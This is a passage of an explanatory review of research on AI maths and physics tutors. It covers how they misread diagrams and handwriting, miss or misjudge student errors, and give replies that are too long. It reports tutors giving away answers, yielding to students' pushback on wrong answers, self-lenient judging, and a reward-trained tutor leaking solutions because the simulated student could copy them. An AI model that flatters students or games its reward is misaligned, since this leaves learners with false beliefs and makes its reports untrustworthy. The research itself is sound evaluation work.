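| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 50.4 | 22.4 | 36.5 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 31.6 | 29.2 | 8.0 | 30.5 | 25.0 |

The best models beat the average student who had taken a course, but they got about half of the optics questions wrong. Those questions involve tracing rays and estimating angles and distances, and Polverini and Gregorcic suspect that this kind of spatial reasoning contributes more to the difficulty than the topic does. Price did not reliably predict accuracy. One run through the questions cost about $4.54 with Claude Opus 4, which scored 57%, and about 10 cents with GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 54%.

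These inventories have circulated for years, so some of the questions may be in the models' training data. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, avoided this problem by using an unpublished test of 21 questions about relative motion. They submitted each question 30 times to each of three models in December 2025 and January 2026. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students. GPT-5.2 got this score with reasoning turned off, and turning it on raised its average to about 85%.

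GPT-5.2 answered one of the questions wrongly all 30 times, even though its physics was correct. In the question, Alice travels along a river by boat while a drone flies straight across. Students are asked whether the drone moves faster relative to Alice than relative to someone sitting on a bridge. It does, whatever the speeds, because the two velocities are perpendicular. If the boat moves at 3 m/s and the drone at 4 m/s, for example, the drone's speed relative to Alice is √(3² + 4²) = 5 m/s. About 84% of the students got this right. GPT-5.2 described the drone's path as partly along the river, then correctly reasoned that for such a path the answer would depend on the speeds.

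Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.2's score on a question about a falling pendulum from 60% to 100%, but it barely helped with the drone question. Extra reasoning can correct a mistake in the physics, but here the model started from the same misreading of the figure. A student would have trouble spotting the error because the explanation fits the scene the model described, and asking again wouldn't help. It would be safer for the tutor to describe the figure first, because a student can check the description without knowing how to solve the problem.

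A model can also answer correctly after misreading a diagram. On a question about liquid in a container sliding down a frictionless slope, Gemini 3 Flash described the picture wrongly in 23 of 30 attempts but chose the right option every time, because its misreading affected only one of the wrong options. This does no harm in a test, but a tutor that explained the picture would pass the error on to the student. When the slope had friction, Gemini 3 Flash was right 57% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 33% and GPT-5.2 3%.

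Newer models look stronger on more conventional diagrams. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% on sets of diagram tasks in mechanics and electromagnetism. ChatGPT-5.1 applied the circuit laws correctly but made minor mistakes about how the parts of a circuit were connected. The older GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave unstable results on a task with a free-body diagram, which shows the forces on an object as arrows. A strong model of late 2026 will probably read an ordinary circuit or force diagram correctly. Misreadings are more likely with hand-drawn scenes in perspective, and with the cheaper models that a tutoring company may prefer.

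### Students' sketches and handwriting

A student's sketch can be harder to read than a printed figure, which is at least meant to be clear. The tutor also has to avoid assuming that the student drew what they should have drawn.

Zammel, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant*, tested AI grading with computer-generated sketches. In one exercise, the student has to draw the velocity over time of a car that goes forward, stops for a few seconds and then reverses. GPT-5.1 gave full credit to a badly distorted graph with broken, branching lines and no clear zero level, and described the flat stretch in the middle as lying at zero velocity. But a flat stretch on a velocity graph shows only that the velocity is constant. Without a clear zero level, the model gave the student credit for showing that the car stopped when the sketch left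 this unclear.

GPT-6 Astra handled a different sketch well. The task was to draw the car's position, and the curve rose to a narrow peak and then fell. The model withheld credit for the stop, explaining that a turning point isn't a sustained halt. This is encouraging because many students confuse the two, but it doesn't show that the newer model is better, since Zammel and colleagues also changed the instructions and the sketches. When they informally asked GPT-6 Astra to criticize the full-credit decision, it identified the unclear zero level but mentioned the broken lines only after a prompt about them.

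*Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (Nath, Bathina and colleagues, 2025) describes FERMAT, the largest test of mathematical handwriting covered here, with 2,244 handwritten solutions to school problems. The researchers started from 609 problems with correct solutions, had GPT-4o insert typical errors, and checked the results themselves. Then 43 people copied the altered solutions by hand and photographed them. In 340 of the solutions, the change was harmless, such as a renamed variable, and a checker should not mark it as an error.

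Nath and colleagues tested how well nine models, all from 2024, could detect, locate and correct the errors. For detection, they averaged the share of faulty solutions a model flagged and the share of harmless ones it accepted. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, and the best result was 0.67. The best models located 56% of errors and produced a correct solution 77% of the time.

Models corrected more solutions than they could find errors in. This is possible because a model can solve the problem afresh without finding where the student went wrong. The student then has a correct solution to copy but no explanation of the error. When the models had to detect an error before locating and correcting it, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate fell from 76% to 50%, as many faulty solutions had already passed as correct at the detection step.

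Four of the models also tried to locate errors in typed versions of the same solutions, and their accuracy rose from roughly 40–45% on handwriting to about 60–65%. Replacing the handwriting with a clean printed image helped much less, so the models had trouble reading mathematics from images in general as well as reading untidy writing.

Current models are probably much better at this, but real homework is messier than a copied-out solution. Dange, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *aiPlato*, describe a physics homework tutor used in a mechanics course at the University of Texas at Arlington. Doodles, scribbles and crossed-out work often caused recognition problems, and most students preferred to type. Software that reads a crossed-out line as part of the solution may criticize a mistake the student has already fixed. The tutor shows the recognized equations line by line beside the student's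 work and lets the student edit them, which seems a sensible precaution for any tutor that accepts photographs.

### Detecting, locating and naming a mistake

Suppose the tutor has read everything correctly and the student has written:

(x + 3)² = 25

x² + 9 = 25

x² = 16

x = 4 or x = −4

A tutor can detect a mistake just by checking the answer. Substituting x = 4 into the original equation, (x + 3)² = 25, gives 7² = 49, not 25. The correct solutions are 2 and −8. Ordinary algebra software can do this check, but the student can't learn the cause of the mistake from the result.

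To find the error, the tutor has to compare each line with the one before. The second line is wrong because (x + 3)² equals x² + 6x + 9, and the student left out the 6x. The later lines follow correctly from the second. A tutor that objected to the last line would send the student to recheck a correct square root.

Identifying the misconception takes more evidence than the second line provides. A student who believes that (a + b)² = a² + b² would write the same thing as one who knows about the middle term but forgot it. The tutor can ask the student to work out (2 + 3)² and 2² + 3², which are 25 and 13, and compare them. A student who made a slip will probably fix the line at once, while one who holds the false rule now has a reason to doubt it. The false belief may also extend beyond squares. If the student also thinks that √(a² + b²) = a + b, the problem is a general habit of applying an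 operation to each term separately, and correcting one formula won't be enough.

Showing a student where a mistake is can help even when the tutor can't be sure what caused it. In an example from aiPlato, a student had to find the gravitational force inside a planet and used a sphere's surface area instead of its volume. The tutor pointed to the two affected lines and gave hints without revealing the answer. Checking the units would also have shown that the result wasn't a mass, because density times area has units of kilograms per metre.

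Models from 2024 were bad even at detecting mistakes. *TutorGym* (2025) tested four of them on individual steps in older tutoring software, and none did better than chance at recognizing incorrect steps. In one set of mathematics topics, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku called most steps correct, so it labelled 81% of the right steps accurately but only 25% of the wrong ones.

A model's skill at solving problems is much easier to test than its skill at finding mistakes, so it would be useful if one predicted the other. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, examined this with GPT-4 and GPT-5. The models attempted 800 problems and, separately, looked for the earliest error in a written solution to each. On competition problems, GPT-5 judged the written solution correctly 70.5% of the time when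 it had solved the problem itself and 24.6% when it hadn't. On primary school word problems, the figures were 50.2% and 16.1%.

The large gap between the solved and unsolved groups may partly reflect how many solutions in each group contained errors, not just how well the model finds mistakes. GPT-5 correctly judged 87.4% of the competition solutions without errors but only 7.4% of those with errors. Models are more likely to solve easy problems, and written solutions to easy problems are more likely to be error-free. If four-fifths of the solutions in the solved group and one-fifth in the unsolved group were error-free, those two rates alone would produce overall scores of about 71% and 23%, almost exactly the reported gap.

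The 7.4% figure is doubtful. In one example, a solution got the signs of sine and cosine wrong, and GPT-4 described the same mistake the human annotator had marked, but its answer counted as wrong because it gave the step number as 3 instead of 2. The benchmark numbers steps from zero, so a model that counted from one would be marked wrong on every faulty solution, even when it had found the mistake. GPT-5 also solved only 30.5% of the competition problems, which is implausibly low for that model.

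Polverini and Gregorcic cite physics research in which a model was better at grading and giving feedback on problems that it could solve itself. But the handwriting results suggest that being able to solve a problem is not enough to grade it or give feedback on it well.

### Missed errors and rejected methods

Another student might solve the same equation by writing (x + 3)² − 5² = 0 and then (x − 2)(x + 8) = 0. This uses the difference of two squares and is correct, but it looks nothing like a stored solution that expands the bracket. A tutor that mainly checks for resemblance may reject it, while one that accepts unfamiliar steps more readily may also accept the incorrect expansion of (x + 3)² as x² + 9.

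Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, measured both failures in propositional logic, where a proof moves from given statements to a conclusion by fixed rules. They chose logic because a computer can list every valid step. They took 516 unfinished proofs from a tutoring system used in a US university course. Seven models each played a student and proposed the next step for each proof. Each model then gave feedback on its own proposals under three sets of instructions, which produced 10,836 pieces of feedback.

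Every model was very good at confirming steps that advanced the proof. The table shows how they did on the other steps.

| Model | Valid but indirect steps called incorrect | Incorrect steps called valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
| o3 | 41% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 55% | 28% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% |

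No model did well in both columns. Llama rejected nearly all work that departed from the shortest route, though its figures rest on a small sample. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted most work. A developer who tested only for missed errors would choose Llama, and students who reasoned differently would have valid work marked wrong.

The models performed almost the same whether they were given the full expert step, with the rule and statements it used, or only its result. Yasir and colleagues conclude that the limits lie in the models' architecture. But the choice of model explained over 95% of the variation in performance, and several of the models were already old when the study appeared, so newer ones might well do better. The models also judged their own mistakes, which they may be more likely to accept than someone else's, so the rates could differ with real students.

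Polite approval in feedback can hide an error. In one case the given statement was "it is not true that G is false and B is true", and the simulated student concluded that G and B are both true. That doesn't follow, since the statement also holds when G is true and B is false. One model reply praised the use of double negation. A second reply, written with the expert solution and the earlier feedback available, called the step a good attempt and suggested another rule, but never said that the step was invalid. Two people rated samples of the feedback and scored it lowest on identifying the error and giving the student something to do next.

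Errors in a student's reasoning are hardest to notice when the answer is right. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studied 20,964 real responses in which students on the mathematics platform Eedi explained their answers. For example, a student asked for (−8) − (−5) might reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that, since there are negatives, the answer must be −3. That is correct, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3.

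Experts had found a misconception behind a correct answer in 343 responses, or 1.6%. Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% of a test sample of these and accepted 94% of the explanations that were sound. That looks like a good performance, but the number of false alarms for each misconception it catches is

false alarms per detection = (1 − s) × f / (s × d)

where s is the share of responses that hide a misconception, f is the share of the others that the model wrongly flags, and d is the share of hidden misconceptions that it catches. With s = 0.016, f = 0.06 and d = 0.84, the result is about 4.4, close to the 4.3 that Imran and Bulathwela report. If 30% of responses hid a misconception, the same model would raise only one false alarm for every six detections. How useful an error detector is therefore depends heavily on how common the error is. Giving Gemini more time to think made the overall balance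 slightly worse.

Question writers can avoid some of this by choosing different numbers. Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of the hidden misconceptions, because a common false rule gave the right answer for the numbers used. Changing (−8) − (−5) to (−5) − (−8) would expose the rule.

It is hard to say in general whether missing an error or rejecting a valid method is worse. A missed error leaves a false belief in place, perhaps until an exam, while a rejected method can make a student give up a sound idea. A tutor that isn't sure can reduce both risks by asking how the student got from one line to the next. Imran and Bulathwela also suggest asking follow-up questions instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The student who used the difference of two squares can then explain it, and the student who wrote x² + 9 may notice the missing term.

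### What a diagnosis needs

In algebra, a misconception often takes the form of a mal-rule, a wrong procedure such as turning 3(x + 2) into 3x + 2. A tutor that identifies the student's mal-rule can predict the student's next mistake and choose a problem that exposes it.

A student's final answer is often not enough to identify the faulty rule, or mal-rule, that produced it. For example, a student who answers 2 instead of ½ to 4x = 2 may have subtracted the 2 from the 4, divided 4 by 2 instead of 2 by 4, or dropped the 4 from the left without dividing the right. The equation 5x = 10 distinguishes these mal-rules because they give −5, ½ and 10 respectively.

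All three are among the 20 misconceptions in MalAlgoLib, a program that generates linear equations with both correct and faulty worked solutions. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to train three small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They studied what a model needs to learn a misconception, either to imitate one student or to give a tutor knowledge of many students' errors.

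Models that learned a single misconception applied it even to equations where it made no sense, and became worse at solving equations correctly. Mixing in correct examples largely solved this, even when they were only 25% of the total. Models that learned ten misconceptions together could reproduce each one and still solve equations correctly when asked. But they needed a lot of data, and 5 to 80 examples of each misconception, about what a classroom might supply, were too few.

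Neither kind of model learned the misconceptions from final answers alone, however many examples it was trained on. Both needed the intermediate steps, which show where the false rule was applied. Most stored student data contains only final answers, so it is harder to train a tutor on real mistakes.

The experiment measured whether models could reproduce a misconception, which is easier than recognizing one in a student's untidy work. In a test called MisconceptDialogue, AI tutors did about as well with a false diagnosis as with a true one, so a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee better teaching. But a tutor in conversation can gather evidence that a file of old answers lacks. If a student types only "x = 2", the tutor can ask to see the steps, or set 5x = 10 and see how the student solves it.

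## Giving away the answer and agreeing with a wrong one

An AI tutor can solve the problem, read the student's work correctly and still reply badly. In the example from Hazra and colleagues, a student asks whether x = 2 solves 3x + 5 = 20. A tutor that gives the full solution leaves the student nothing to work out. Another might correctly say no, but then agree that 2 is correct if the student objects that it is in the class notes.

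A tutor has to give students enough help to get unstuck without doing so much of the work that they learn little. Education researchers call this the assistance dilemma.

### How training rewards both failures

Developers usually train a general chatbot on people's ratings before releasing it. Google also trained LearnLM on ratings, but a general chatbot's raters just choose the reply they prefer. A rater comparing two replies about 3x + 5 = 20 will often find the full solution more helpful than a guiding question. The question proves useful only if the student solves the equation alone several messages later, which the rater never sees.

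Even a slight preference among raters for full solutions can teach a chatbot to give away answers. If 60% of raters choose the full solution, the model trained to predict their ratings will score it higher, and the chatbot will then learn to favour it for every student. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) also point out in *The Assistance Dilemma* that much of the text LLMs first learn from consists of questions followed directly by answers, so a chatbot tends to give answers even before anyone has rated its responses.

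Ratings can favour agreement too. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that preference training rewards smooth, satisfying conversation, whereas correcting a misconception usually involves some friction. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable. But the effect depends largely on what raters are asked to judge. Google's raters scored LearnLM on how well it followed teaching instructions. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues found in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) that LearnLM 2.0 gave away the solution in only 0.9% of simulated tutoring dialogues, compared with 35% for GPT-4o.

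### How often chatbots give the answer

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, used an automatic classifier to label 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, gave to 203 students doing programming assignments in a university AI course. The model had been told only to be a helpful assistant, not to teach. It gave a complete solution in 55.2% of replies, explained an approach in 40.3%, and offered a hint in 0.3%. The true share of complete solutions was probably higher, because when two of the researchers checked 300 replies by hand, they found that the classifier had labelled 57 solutions as explanations but only nine explanations as solutions.

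Lee and colleagues found that the amount of help students received barely predicted their scores in three later exams, once earlier grades and the students' own messages were accounted for. This is weak evidence that the help was harmless, because almost every reply was an explanation or a solution, so the help varied little.

Newer models give away the solution less often when tutoring. Macina and colleagues had models tutor a simulated student on 494 mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave away the solution in 5% of dialogues, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 7% and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B in 9%, while the older Qwen3-14B did so in 98%. These figures depend heavily on the test. Qwen2.5-7B gave away the solution in 93% of dialogues in this test but in only 29% in an earlier one by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, which used a different judge and shorter dialogues. Macina and colleagues also counted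 a reply as giving away the solution if it left the student only a trivial step, such as dividing 15 by 3.

Some evidence suggests that taking answers does more harm than taking hints. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 adults practised fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. A randomly chosen group could consult GPT-5, which already had the solutions. Everyone then did three problems without it. The GPT-5 group solved 71% of them, and the others solved 77%. Within the GPT-5 group, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% and skipped 13%, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%.

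These two kinds of user had scored about the same on a short test beforehand. But they chose how to use GPT-5, and people who ask for answers may care less about the task. The random assignment shows that access to GPT-5 lowered later scores on average, as unrestricted access to GPT-4 did in a school trial by Bastani and colleagues. It doesn't show that a tutor limited to hints would have avoided the loss.

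### What happens in longer conversations

A tutor may begin with a good hint and give in five messages later, which a test of single replies would miss. In March 2026, Hazra and colleagues published SafeTutors, a test containing 3,135 single student messages and 2,820 dialogues of five to eight turns in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The student presses the tutor harder as each dialogue goes on. Three LLM judges voted on whether the tutor's behaviour was harmful.

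The 11 kinds of harm in SafeTutors concern the student's thinking, trust in sources, self-checking, motivation, stage of development, course goals, study habits, academic honesty, factual knowledge, critical reflection and relationship with the tutor. The average harm rate was higher in the dialogues than in single replies, by about 6 percentage points for physics and chemistry and 11 points for mathematics.

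The best-known result is a rise in "pedagogical" harm from 17.7% in single replies to 77.8% in dialogues. These figures cover only one of the 11 kinds of harm, the student's relationship with the tutor, meaning excessive trust in the AI, dependence on it and emotional attachment. They don't mean that tutors gave away the answer in 77.8% of dialogues. Hazra and colleagues measured answer-giving separately, in single replies. Qwen2.5-72B gave away 37.9% of answers in chemistry, while the models that did so least gave away about 15%.

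Part of the rise may come from having more chances to fail. The rates count each dialogue once, however many replies it contains. Suppose a tutor failed in 17.7% of its replies, independently, and one failure was enough for the judges to call the whole dialogue harmful. Then the share of eight-turn dialogues with at least one failure would be

1 − (1 − 0.177)⁸ ≈ 0.79

or 79%, very close to the reported figure. Extra chances can't explain everything, though, because false or misleading information became less common, falling from 60.5% in single replies to 11.9% in dialogues. The dialogues also put more pressure on the tutor, so SafeTutors can't show how much harm comes from length alone.

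The rates of some harms varied by subject. In mathematics dialogues, tutors discouraged self-checking 92.8% of the time. They undermined students' judgement of evidence and sources 26.0% of the time in mathematics, compared with around 80% in physics and chemistry, perhaps because students can check an answer such as x = 5 by substitution but have to take many scientific facts on trust.

Larger models were not reliably safer. In single replies, Qwen2.5-72B had a lower harm rate than the 7B version in 17 of the 33 combinations of subject and harm, a higher rate in 14, and the same rate in two. In physics dialogues, the rate of departures from the course's goals was 95% for the smaller model and 25% for the larger one, but this comparison seems to rest on only 20 dialogues.

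Ten of the 11 models were open-weight, many of them small and already old by 2026, so the rates are weak evidence of how today's strongest tutors behave. The exception, GPT-5-mini, did much better than most of the others on single replies, and a developer who tested only those would have thought it fairly safe. But in mathematics, its average rate across the 11 harms rose from about 34% in single replies to 76% in dialogues.

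### Backing down when the student objects

SafeTutors covers many kinds of failure, while EduFrameTrap, which Kasneci and Kasneci released in May 2026, focuses on sycophancy. It contains 360 misconceptions from six subjects, including mathematics and physics. In each dialogue, the student states a misconception, the tutor responds, and the student pushes back. Only the tutor's reply to that pushback is scored. The dialogues vary the student's confidence across three levels and use three kinds of pressure.

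A student can pressure a tutor to accept a wrong answer by appealing to authority, saying that the notes or the teacher agree, or by making correction socially awkward, asking the tutor not to say the answer is wrong. The third kind of pressure is a technical argument that belongs in a different context. For instance, a student might defend (x + 3)² = x² + 9 by pointing out that the missing 6x vanishes in arithmetic modulo 2, where only remainders after division by 2 matter. That is true, but the expansion is still wrong in school algebra.

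Kasneci and Kasneci tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 252 of the misconceptions. Each model gave in to pressure about 14% of the time overall, but they gave in to different kinds of pressure.

| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 gave in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Technical argument from another context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea not to be told the answer is wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

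The student's confidence had little effect on GPT-5.2's responses. Claude gave in to technical arguments 27.0% of the time when the student was tentative, compared with 12.3% and 14.3% at the two higher levels of confidence. A tutor that resists assertive students may therefore still give in to hesitant ones.

Chemistry had the highest failure rate, at 17.5%, and biology the lowest, at 10.4%. Mathematics and physics were both between 13% and 14%. More than half of the mathematics failures involved a technical argument, and Claude gave in to 26.2% of the technical arguments in that subject. Half of the physics failures involved deferring to notes or a teacher. A mathematics tutor therefore needs to bring the student back to the rules of the course, while a physics tutor needs to be able to say that the notes are wrong or that the student may have misread them.

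GPT-5.2 and Claude also judged the replies, and they disagreed on 11.7% of them. GPT-5.2 found no sycophancy in its own replies, although it was lenient with Claude's too. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 disputed cases and classed 520 as sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, and they rejected ten. If the same share of all the passed replies deserved rejection, the overall failure rate would be about 23% instead of 14%, though with a sample this small it could plausibly be from 19% to 29%.

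### When softening a correction is good teaching

Some of these supposed failures may be reasonable teaching decisions, since research on feedback has found that correction sometimes makes performance worse. Deferring to the notes can also make sense. If −5 has no square root according to the notes, the tutor would be right to hesitate before introducing complex numbers.

Kasneci and Kasneci count softness as a failure only when a tutor under pressure endorses or substantially blurs the misconception. Suppose a student says the solution to 3x + 5 = 20 is 2. A tutor who replies, "Trying a number was a good idea. What do you get when you put 2 in?" is gentle without accepting the answer. A tutor who says, "I can see why your notes say 2", and moves on to the next problem is just as gentle but leaves the mistake uncorrected.

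This answers the objection in clear cases, but many replies are borderline, and "substantially blur" leaves room for judgement. The two judges disagreed mostly about these replies. Kasneci and Kasneci nearly always took the stricter side, and a teacher who favoured softer correction might have passed some of them. Only a study of what students believe after such replies could settle the matter.

### Instructions and study modes

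The easiest remedy is to tell the model how to teach. Macina and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated tutoring situations, first with plain instructions and then with the scoring criteria added. The table shows how well three models avoided giving too much help and how much they pushed the student to reason carefully. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Avoiding too much help: plain | With criteria | Pushing for careful reasoning: plain | With criteria |
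|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

These large improvements show that strong models can withhold help when asked. But the improvements probably overstate the benefit to students, because the instructions described exactly what the judge would reward.

Fixing one fault can also make another worse. In an experiment reported in *EduWild* (2026), one hundred college students used the original versions of ten chatbots that teachers had set up, and another hundred used versions with extra instructions. The extra instructions reduced how often the chatbots skipped parts of the teacher's planned activity, from 43.9% to 32.2%. But instructions meant to limit hints and questions seemed to make the chatbots give answers sooner.

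Study modes build such instructions into chatbots for the public. ChatGPT's study mode asks guiding questions and checks understanding. Google's Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and adds short checks, according to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025), and Anthropic offers a similar Learning Mode. When *TeachLM* (2025) compared the three informally, ChatGPT still gave answers away with little prompting, and none of them spent much time finding out what the student knew or wanted to learn.

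Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) describes an educator's experience with the same feature. Asked to write 0.000084 in scientific notation, the educator deliberately answered incorrectly with 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. Study mode identified the error and explained how to get 8.4 × 10⁻⁵. In other sessions, it implied that the educator had mastered material they clearly hadn't. It also said it wouldn't write an essay, then rewrote the opening paragraph as an "example". These are one person's impressions, but they show how a tutor can follow its instructions at first and depart from them later.

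OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) summarizes the company's randomized trial of study mode. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. Students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than those who used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. The comparison group didn't use ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether guiding questions work better than direct answers.

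OpenAI's August 2026 version of ChatGPT for under-18s shows reminders to switch to study mode when a student seems to be taking a shortcut on homework. Teenagers or their parents can also choose hours when study mode is on by default. These features make it easier to stick to a decision to study, but a determined student can still get the answer elsewhere.

### Training a model to teach

When it launched study mode, OpenAI said it planned to train the behaviour into its main models eventually. The difficulty is deciding what to reward. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a small tutor in conversation with a simulated student. After each dialogue, the student tried the same problem again, and the tutor received

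reward = s − λ × v

where s is the share of the student's attempts that were correct, v is 1 if LLM judges found that the tutor had given away the answer or taught badly and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If telling the answer raises s to 0.9 and giving hints raises it to 0.6, telling earns more unless λ is above 0.3.

With no penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of dialogues, and the student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points. With a penalty of λ = 1.5, it gave away only 5.4% of solutions, and the gain fell to 21.2 points. Much of the larger gain wasn't learning, because the student could still see the tutor's messages during the second attempt and could copy the answer.

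Macina and colleagues changed the test to prevent this. After a dialogue about 3x + 5 = 20, for example, the student might have to solve 4x + 3 = 31, with all the tutor's messages hidden. Only what the student had written remained visible. They measured improvement as

gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

so a student who went from 40% to 55% would have a gain of 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. The tutor also received a fixed penalty, whatever the gain, if it said anything false, confirmed a student's mistake or handed over the solution.

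The new test alone did not stop the tutor giving answers. Without the fixed penalty, a small model with 4 billion parameters gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, compared with 31% with it. The simulated student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. A simulated student apparently benefits as much from copying a solution as from working it out. Human students may not, which is a good reason to be cautious about tutors trained without people.

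The largest trained model, Eduardo-27B, gave away solutions in 9% of dialogues, as often as the model it started from. In the other simulated situations, however, the share of its teaching moves that supplied an answer fell from 15.5% to 2.2%, and the share that asked the student to justify something rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. With plain instructions, it scored 0.76 for avoiding too much help, better than Claude Opus 4.8. When both models were given the scoring criteria, Claude scored 0.97 and Eduardo-27B scored 0.86. Training seems most useful for making a smaller, cheaper model teach well without elaborate instructions.

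As a side effect, Eduardo-27B completely stopped asking students to work on their own. Each training dialogue covered one problem and rewarded the tutor at the end, so withdrawing help over several problems, as a good teacher would, brought no benefit. Encouragement also remained rare because it earned no reward. *PEARL* (2026) describes a training method that does score emotional support, along with accuracy, guidance and not leaking the answer.

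It is less clear whether training can stop a tutor from backing down. The penalty for confirming a mistake should help, but the simulated student had no instructions to argue, so the tutor may have had little practice at resisting pressure. Kasneci and Kasneci measured the problem and recommend training models to be "kind-but-correct", but they did not test that solution.

### Students who want the answer

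A tutor that withholds answers works only if students go along with it. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) scored how far students followed the tutor's lead in 9,490 conversations, from −1 (ignored it) to 1 (followed it fully). Conversations from four collections used to develop and test tutors averaged between 0.59 and 0.80. Conversations with two real chatbots instructed to give hints, one for university science and engineering and one for English writing, averaged only 0.30 and 0.36. A developer who relied on the standard test conversations would expect far more cooperation than real students give.

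In one conversation on the science and engineering platform, the tutor kept offering hints until the student demanded the answer, then provided it. Students can ignore a chatbot's question without social consequences, whereas refusing a human tutor's feels rude. They can also stop using the chatbot, and most students offered Khanmigo in the Tennessee trial hardly used it.

Neagu and colleagues argue that ignoring a hint isn't always bad for learning. A student who has been stuck for hours may need a direct answer, and one who changes the subject may have found a more useful question. Their scores don't distinguish these students from those who just want to finish their homework, because the scores measure cooperation, not learning. A tutor could ask what the student has already tried before deciding how much to reveal. If it then shows how to solve 3x + 5 = 20, it can set 4x + 3 = 31 for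 the student to solve alone.

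## Long replies and broken notation

A hint that reveals just enough doesn't help if the student stops reading before reaching it or if its formula displays incorrectly. A test of mathematical accuracy would miss both problems, because what the model wrote may be correct.

### What a beginner loses in a long reply

Working memory holds the information people are thinking about, and it has room for only a few items at once. Cognitive load theory, an influential account of learning, builds on this limit. It distinguishes the effort a problem itself requires from the extra effort caused by how the problem is presented. The extra effort takes up working memory without helping the student learn.

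Suppose a horizontal force of 20 N pulls a 4 kg box along a level floor, and friction is 8 N. A student divides 20 by 4 and gets an acceleration of 5 m/s². The correct value is (20 − 8) / 4 = 3 m/s², because friction cancels part of the pull. A chatbot might reply like this:

> Great effort! You clearly know Newton's second law, one of the most important ideas in mechanics. It tells us that the net force on an object equals its mass times its acceleration, or F = ma. The unit of force is the newton, and 1 N gives a mass of 1 kg an acceleration of 1 m/s².
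>
> Several forces can act on an object at once. Gravity pulls the box down, and the floor pushes it up by the same amount. Friction acts against the motion, and it depends on the surfaces and on how hard they press together. Remember that forces in opposite directions partly or fully cancel.
>
> With all of this in mind, have another look at the force in your calculation. Would you like me to draw a diagram?

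All of this is true, but what the student needs is the point about friction, and nothing marks it as the important one. A physics teacher would spot it at once. A beginner also has to consider the newton, the push of the floor and the surfaces, because knowing what to ignore is part of knowing the subject. A shorter hint does the sorting for the student:

> You divided the 20 N pull by the mass. What other force acts on the box along the floor?

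If the student can't think of one, the tutor can ask why the box slows down when the pulling stops. The tutor can bring up anything else from the long reply later if the student needs it.

### How LLMs and human tutors compare

Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, compared how expert tutors, novice tutors and seven LLMs responded to the same student mistakes in 296 school mathematics dialogues. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, wrote substantially longer replies than the experts. The models' replies were also harder to read, by a standard formula based on sentence and word length. Novices wrote the shortest replies but got low ratings for quality, so shorter replies aren't necessarily better.

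Length had no detectable association with rated quality after controlling for other features of the replies. Replies that pressed the student to check an answer tended to get higher ratings, and more polite replies slightly lower ones. But the raters judged whether a reply identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and told the student what to do next. A long reply can easily do all four, and the raters weren't children trying to follow it. The result therefore doesn't show whether extra words would hinder students.

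Instructions can greatly affect the length of an AI tutor's replies. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who answers 99 when asked for 6 times 9 + 2. Without guidance on tutoring, GPT-4o worked through both steps, gave the answer, 56, and invited further questions. With a list of steps for responding to mistakes, it wrote a shorter reply that left the work to the student, asking only for 6 times 9 and then for the result of adding 2.

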